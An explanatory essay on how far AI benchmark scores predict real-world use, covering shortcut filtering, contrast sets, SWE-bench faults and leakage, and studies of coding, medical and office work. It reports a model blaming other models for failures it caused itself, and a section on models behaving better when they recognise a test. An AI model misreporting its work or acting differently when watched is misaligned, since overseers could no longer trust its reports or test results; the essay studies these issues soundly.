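The size of the gains depends on the training run and the scoring method. On CV-Bench, the gain ranged from about 13 to 18 points when Brown and colleagues repeated the training. For multiple-choice questions, the table gives the average probability of the right option. Counting right answers instead changes MMMU's −0.7 to +5.4. A small gain also shows only that this particular model learned little from the training.

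A developer can exploit the patterns in a test's questions without having the questions themselves. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 questions that followed VSI-Bench's templates but were about other rooms. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 without it, so the model could have made most of its apparent progress in spatial understanding without using the video.

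They then wrote filters by hand for each type of question. The filters removed 2,768 of the 5,130 questions, including those about objects of typical size for their kind.

| Trained video model | All questions | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| With video | 57.1 | 48.7 |
| Without video | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Difference | 12.4 | 16.7 |

Any filter that removes easy questions will lower scores, so the difference between the two rows is more informative than either row. Removing the same number of questions at random left the difference at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automatic procedure modelled on AFLite widened the difference to between 14.1 and 14.7. On MMMU, automatically removing 100 questions changed another model's difference from 6.7 to 7.5, well within the range for random removals. This fits the finding that MMMU has few patterns to remove.

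The filtered VSI-Bench is a better test of whether a model looks at the video, but it probably predicts the model's accuracy in ordinary rooms less well. Most dishwashers are about the same size, which is useful for a robot to know. Removing the typical ones leaves a test full of unusual objects, so a model may learn to guess that an object isn't the usual size. Brown and colleagues offer the filtered version as a separate test to be used alongside the original. They acknowledge that pruning can create new patterns, and they did not repeat the stress test on the filtered version.

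### Changing the answer with a small edit

Editing breaks the link between clue and answer without removing any items. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid workers to change items just enough to make a different label correct. In one SNLI pair, the premise "A woman is cutting something with scissors" entails the hypothesis "A woman uses a tool". A worker changed the premise to "A woman is reading something about scissors", which made the pair a contradiction.

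Workers wrote a new premise for each of the two other labels, so every hypothesis occurs with all three labels. A model that ignores the premise gives the same answer each time and is right on exactly one of the three pairs. A network trained on SNLI's hypotheses alone scored 69.0% on the original pairs and 15.4% on those with new premises. The design implies almost exactly this drop. In the 69% of cases where the network was right on the original pair, it is wrong on both new ones. In the other 31%, it is right on one of the two, which gives 0.31 / 2 = 15.5%.

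BERT could read both sentences and had trained on all of SNLI, but its accuracy still fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on pairs with new premises and 74.3% on pairs with new hypotheses. Other workers had confirmed the new labels. The new pairs may also be harder in other ways, so shortcuts may not account for the full drops.

Kaushik and colleagues did the same with film reviews, and their results show that an edited dataset can mislead when used alone. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,707 original reviews scored 80.0% on other originals and 51.0% on edited ones. Trained on edited reviews, it scored 91.2% on edited ones and 58.3% on originals. Words such as "horror" occur more often in negative reviews. The workers left these words in place when they reversed the opinion, so in the edited reviews they go with positive labels. The 91.2% score suggests that the workers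 also had writing habits of their own.

Training on both original and edited reviews cancels the clue. The same classifier then scored 83.7% on originals and 87.3% on edited reviews. The benefit extended beyond the edited test: BERT trained on both versions scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, compared with 80.0% when trained on the same number of original film reviews. The whole project cost $10,778, and a worker needed about five minutes per review, which is a lot of time and money for a training set but not for a test.

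Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, recommend editing only test data and want experts to make the edits, preferably the people who built the dataset. The original item and its edited versions form a contrast set. In one pair, "They demanded talks with local US commanders" becomes "They demanded talks with great urgency", so the phrase beginning with "with" describes the demand instead of the talks. The grammar-analysis program they tested usually scored above 95% on a standard benchmark, but it got both versions right in only 17.3% of such pairs.

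Models did worse on the contrast sets than on the original tests for all ten datasets. For four of the datasets, people who had not written the edits answered at least 100 items and their edited versions. The table shows those four and DROP, where model scores fell the most.

| Dataset | Model, original | Model, edited | People, original | People, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb (film reviews) | 93.8 | 84.2 | 94.3 | 93.9 |
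| PERSPECTRUM (arguments for and against a claim) | 90.3 | 85.7 | 91.5 | 90.3 |
| Quoref (reading) | 70.5 | 55.4 | 95.2 | 88.4 |
| ROPES (reading) | 47.7 | 32.5 | 76.0 | 73.0 |
| DROP (reading and arithmetic) | 79.9 | 54.2 | – | – |

The human scores make it unlikely that difficulty explains the drops on IMDb and ROPES. On Quoref, people also lost almost 7 points, so part of the model's 15-point drop probably comes from harder questions. DROP has no human comparison, and its editors added reasoning steps to some questions. But the model scored 67.5 on those questions, compared with 47.3 on questions where the editors had changed the order of events.

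Gardner and colleagues also report how often a model gets every item in a contrast set right. A low figure here is less damning than it looks, because the model has to get several items right at once. On NLVR2, where a model judges whether a sentence is true of two pictures, the figure was 30.1%. A typical NLVR2 set has one original and two edited items, and the model scored 76.4% on originals and 61.1% on edited ones. If its errors were unrelated, it would get all three right about 29% of the time (0.764 × 0.611 × 0.611).

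For most of the datasets, an edit took one to three minutes on average, so a thousand edits would take an expert about 17 to 50 hours. The edits cover only the changes the expert thought of. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model has learned the wrong rule, but not that it has learned the right one.

### Writing against a model

Dataset makers can also let people search for a model's mistakes instead of guessing which edits will expose a shortcut. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), known as ANLI, workers wrote hypotheses that should fool a model but not another person. They saw at once whether each attempt had worked, and other people checked the successful ones. The workers wrote against BERT in the first of three rounds and against RoBERTa in the other two. Before each new round, the researchers retrained the target model on the items collected so far. Dynabench,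 a platform from 2021, made this process continuous, with people writing new items with a model in the loop.

The method finds weaknesses quickly, and the workers did not need to be experts. But the items it collects depend on the target model. In an invented example, model A answers 90% of ordinary questions correctly and model B answers 80%, and B fails on 60% of the questions that A gets wrong. On a test made only of A's mistakes, A scores 0% and B scores 40%, although A is the better model.

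ANLI shows signs of this effect. Phang and colleagues trained many models on SNLI and MultiNLI and tested them on ANLI. On the second and third rounds, most models scored about as well as guessing, and only the largest DeBERTa models, the strongest in the comparison, did better. RoBERTa, the model those rounds were written to fool, scored clearly below chance. So ANLI still distinguished the strongest models from the rest, but it was unfair to RoBERTa. Phang and colleagues had only two target models to study, so they do not draw firm conclusions about the size of the effect.

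Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, object to collecting items that current models fail on. They argue that this guarantees low scores but "ultimately only obscures the abilities that we want our benchmarks to measure". They prefer larger tests with more reliable labels. Their objection is convincing when someone uses the score to predict performance in ordinary use, because nobody knows how often such items come up there. It is less convincing when the aim is to find and fix errors.

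Items written to fool a model have had mixed results even as training data. *Adversarial NLI* reports that training on them produced the best results at the time on existing inference benchmarks. Later studies cited by Phang and colleagues found that such data improved models on other adversarial tests but made them worse on data from other sources, except when the data was collected over many rounds.

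## How well do benchmark scores predict performance in use?

Filtering and editing can show that a model relies on a clue, but not how much this matters to the people who use the model. To find out, researchers have to compare a score with an outcome outside the test, such as whether a software project would accept a model's code or a client would accept its work. Researchers have made only a few such comparisons so far, because someone has to use or judge the model's output each time, which is slow and expensive.

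### Code that passes the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* is one of the more careful studies of this question. In it, project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The maintainers came from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, which supply 95 of its 500 problems. They reviewed 296 changes, 265 of which had passed the tests, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. The changes came from five models, the newest of which were GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

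Maintainers' decisions are partly a matter of taste. To allow for this, METR also gave them 47 changes that people had written and the projects had already accepted. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these, so METR calculated

adjusted merge rate = share of problems with an accepted change / 0.68.

On average, the models passed the tests on about 56% of the 95 problems, and the maintainers would have merged their changes for about 21%. The adjustment raises the merge rate to a little over 30%, which narrows the gap from 35 percentage points to the published 24.

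The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good changes equally often whether a person or a model wrote them. Some of METR's choices helped the models, such as telling maintainers not to demand new tests, which a project would normally expect. The review was also less realistic because the problems were old and the maintainers could not run their usual automated checks.

METR also asked how close each change came to being acceptable. When it counted every change rated above 80% as a success, the models' success rate was still only about half their test scores, while about 85% of the human changes met a similar standard. Objections to final details therefore explain only part of the gap at most. Some of the rejected changes were untidy, but others broke unrelated code or did not fix the reported problem.

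The test score could also rise without much benefit to a project. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of changes that maintainers would have merged barely increased, because they rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor quality. Across all five models, the test score rose 9.6 points a year faster than the merge rate. This is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when the comparison includes only models that were the best available at release.

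The newest model in the study is from 2025. In June 2026 the AI company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a maintainer would merge a change. More than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours each on its tasks and wrote the grading criteria for their own projects, according to AI Beat (2026). Vellum's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5 Benchmarks Explained* says Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 scored 29.3% on the hardest part. The same model led SWE-bench Verified that month with 95.0%, according to Digital Applied (2026). FrontierCode's hardest tasks are also more difficult than those in SWE-bench Verified, so the 66-point difference does not measure how much unacceptable code passes ordinary tests.

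### Faulty tests, leaked answers and unmeasured quality

Three faults distort the SWE-bench Verified score. Tests that reject correct solutions lower it, while leaked answers and tests that accept poor code raise it.

OpenAI examined 138 problems that one of its models often failed. In 35.5% of them, the tests required details of one particular solution. For example, one test imports a function called get_annotation, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for something the description left out. One description covers a single bug, but the original programmer fixed three at once and the tests check all three. Another 5.1% had other faults.

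OpenAI looked for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem for up to 15 turns. All three could recall details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced parts of one description and its solution word for word when given only the problem's ID number. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but this test didn't measure how many points they gained from it.

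The latest scores give a rough idea of how much these two faults matter. OpenAI's auditors found faults in 82 problems. If nobody could pass those without luck or leaked information, the best possible honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%,

or 418 problems. Claude Fable 5's 95.0% corresponds to 475, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82. It may have remembered the solutions, or it may have been good at guessing what the original programmers would do. The auditors also described the faulty problems as "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may have been solvable after all. In any case, an improvement from 84% to 95% on this benchmark is weak evidence of better programming.

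METR's maintainers found less fault with the tests. They looked at 31 failed changes, covering 27 problems, and found a valid change for only one of the problems. The two results are compatible because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while METR's maintainers checked whether it had done so. A model's change can be wrong even if the test is unfair. METR's sample is also small and covers only three projects.

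Even with flawless tests and problems that no model had seen, coding benchmarks would still leave some aspects of quality unmeasured. A program can check that a function returns the right value, but someone has to read the code to judge whether it is good enough to keep in the project for years.

The software through which a model works can change its score. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page reports that model performance improved significantly in February 2026 after the research organisation upgraded that software and the limits on how much text a model could process. A company using different tools may therefore get better or worse results than the published score.

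### A diagnosis that does not reach the patient

Language models achieve nearly perfect scores on medical licensing exams. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether members of the public benefit from the models' medical knowledge. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios from a set of ten, and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group that could use any source.

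| | Relevant condition named | Right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group did at least as well as the people who had a model. Bean, Payne and colleagues conclude that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement.

To benefit from a model, a person has to describe the symptoms well enough, the model has to name the right condition, and the person has to accept its answer. If the model's step always succeeded 94.9% of the time and people had no other way to find the condition, then describing the symptoms and accepting the answer would together have succeeded in at most

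0.345 / 0.949 ≈ 36%

of cases. That would happen if each succeeded 60% of the time. The calculation is a simplification, since a poor description also makes the model's answer worse. It does show how a long conversation with two ordinary weak points can waste most of an excellent score.

The conversations fit this account. According to Nature Asia (2026), the researchers read 30 of them and found that participants often gave incomplete or wrong information and that the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations had predicted these difficulties.

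The failure in the Oxford trial came from the limited scope of the benchmark rather than from shortcut learning. The X-ray networks that recognised hospitals had not learned enough about pneumonia, and scans from a new hospital exposed this. In the Oxford trial, the scenarios were the same in both conditions, and the models could identify the illness when they had the full text. But the task changed to include drawing information out of a layperson and giving an answer that the person would understand and trust. A larger or better controlled set of exam questions would still not test those skills.

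The participants were acting out an illness, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently. The study also used only ten scenarios, and all three models date from 2024. Newer models may ask better questions, but a higher exam score would not be evidence that they do.

### Does a test measure what its name promises?

The medical result is a problem of construct validity. A licensing exam may be a valid test of medical knowledge but a poor test of the ability to advise patients, so the validity of a score depends on the claim it is used to support.

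Experts can check whether a benchmark's items cover the ability it is meant to measure. Researchers can check whether its scores agree with other tests of the same ability and agree less with tests of different abilities. They can also check whether the scores predict an outcome people care about, as in the comparisons with merged code and medical advice.

SWE-bench Verified covers only a narrow part of software engineering. Its problems are real, but they all come from Python projects, and most are small. The human solutions in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, compared with over 500 in an earlier METR study of larger changes.

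*Measuring what Matters* found that many language model benchmarks come without any evidence of construct validity. They may still be valid, but a buyer has little reason to assume so.

### Paid projects and office work

The Remote Labor Index makes testing more like real use by taking its items from paid work. It has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include designing a ring, animating an advertisement and drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare the AI system's work on each project with what a paid professional delivered, and count the project as automated if the AI system's work is at least as good.

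When the index first appeared, the best system automated 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, less than eight months later. Better models account for only part of this improvement. The newer systems could also use more than 30 professional programs, had up to 24 hours per project, and worked with a second AI agent that criticised their drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other new models. Customers would probably want such tools too, so the higher figure is still the relevant one for those who can afford them.

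The index also shows why judges have to check more than whether a file looks finished. When asked to redesign a bathroom, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the accompanying 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety had tuned an automated judge to match human verdicts on earlier models, but it overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research, analysing data and designing graphics. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria an employee's work would have to meet. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the models' work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of runs produced no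 answer. It then reported these failures as a finding about those models.

The gap between 65% and zero is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose, for illustration, that a task has ten criteria and that a model meets each with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it meets all ten is

p¹⁰.

This is only 1.3% for p = 0.65, but 60% for p = 0.95 and 90% for p = 0.99. A steady improvement in partial scores can therefore have little practical effect for a long time, then a large effect quickly. Real criteria are not independent, and an employer may accept a small fault, so the actual change could be more gradual.

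The newest results are consistent with earlier ones. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. Two of them, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks.

Part of this failure comes from how Epoch chose the tasks. By October it had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one attempt, and its staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that a model can do lowers its score, as adversarial filtering does. An estimate of the share of Epoch's work that AI can do would need to include the charts. The results also come from one research organisation, whose standards and tasks may be unusual.

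### What the scores do predict

None of this means that benchmark scores are empty. If they reflected only the peculiarities of each test, a model's results on different benchmarks would have little to do with one another. The Epoch Capabilities Index depends on the opposite being true. It assigns each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D, and looks for the values that best fit

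expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D))),

where α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, and Epoch AI uses this overlap to place easy and hard tests on one scale.

The index also agrees fairly well with a measure that Epoch did not design, METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that a model can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, chrisg777's notes on the paper behind the index, reports that the combined scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.753 on held-out data. The median R² for single benchmarks was 0.62, though each of those comparisons covered at most 13 models. Progress on both measures also sped up in 2024. After April of that year,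 the best score on the index grew almost twice as fast as in the two years before, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because later models score higher on almost everything, and any two quantities that rise over the years will correlate even if neither causes the other. A time horizon is also a test result. On the Remote Labor Index, projects that took professionals longer were no harder for the models, so a horizon measured on programming tasks cannot simply be extended to other paid work.

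Comparing models that were available at the same time avoids much of this problem. The table shows three from mid-2026.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | FrontierCode, hardest part | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.0% | 29.3% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 88.6% | 13.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | under 88% | 5.7% | 6.3% |

The three models rank in the same order in all three columns, even though SWE-bench Verified has serious faults and most of the freelance projects are not about programming. Three models is a very small sample, and the gap of only five projects between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Remote Labor Index could be chance. But the pattern matches what researchers found with image classifiers, whose ranking carried over to new data far better than their accuracy did. A buyer could reasonably have picked Fable 5 from any of the columns, but could not have predicted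 from the first that it would complete about one freelance project in six.

An overall score can hide differences that matter. GPT-6 Astra led the Epoch Capabilities Index with 166, ahead of Fable 5.1 with 164. On software engineering benchmarks alone, however, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). A company looking for a programming assistant should give more weight to the software engineering score.

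### Models that recognise a test

A score can also depend on whether the model recognises that it is being tested. This matters most in tests of behaviour, such as whether a model follows safety rules when breaking them would be easier. If a model takes a share q of situations to be tests, and behaves well with probability a in those and b in the others, it behaves well at an overall rate of qa + (1 − q)b. With invented values of a = 99% and b = 80%, a model that recognises 90% of test items but mistakes 10% of real situations for tests would score 97.1% in the test and behave well 81.9% of the time in use. Recognition acts like a confound here because it accompanies good behaviour in the test but is mostly absent in use. If a and b are equal, recognition does not change the score, so evidence of recognition alone does not prove that a score is too high. Developers can make tests more realistic,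 but they cannot easily confirm that a model has not recognised a test, since it may do so without mentioning it.

### Which gaps could better data close?

How to close a gap between score and use depends on its cause.

| Cause | Example | Would better data collection help? |
|---|---|---|
| Clues in the items | The hospital in a chest X-ray | Yes, if the collectors suspect the clue and can control it |
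| Unrepresentative items | Small fixes from Python projects | Yes, by sampling from the intended work |
| Faulty answers or tests | The unmentioned function name | Yes, with expert review |
| Leaked items | Solutions recalled from training | Yes, until the new items leak |
| Unmeasured quality | Code that works but is hard to maintain | Little, because the scoring has to change |
| Missing users | Patients who leave out symptoms | Little, because people have to take part in the test |
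| Recognition of the test | Better behaviour when watched | Partly, if realistic items are harder to recognise |

The two most directly measured gaps come mainly from causes that better test items would not remove. Maintainers' standards accounted for a 24-point gap in METR's study, and in the medical study, involving members of the public lowered the rate of correct diagnoses by about 60 points. Neither study tested whether the models also relied on clues, so the results do not show that clues are unimportant. For example, a model might do well on exam-style medical scenarios partly because they include only symptoms that matter. Researchers could check this by adding the irrelevant details that real patients mention and testing the model without a user. If its accuracy stayed near 95%, they could rule out that clue, but they would still need people to test how well the model works in conversation.
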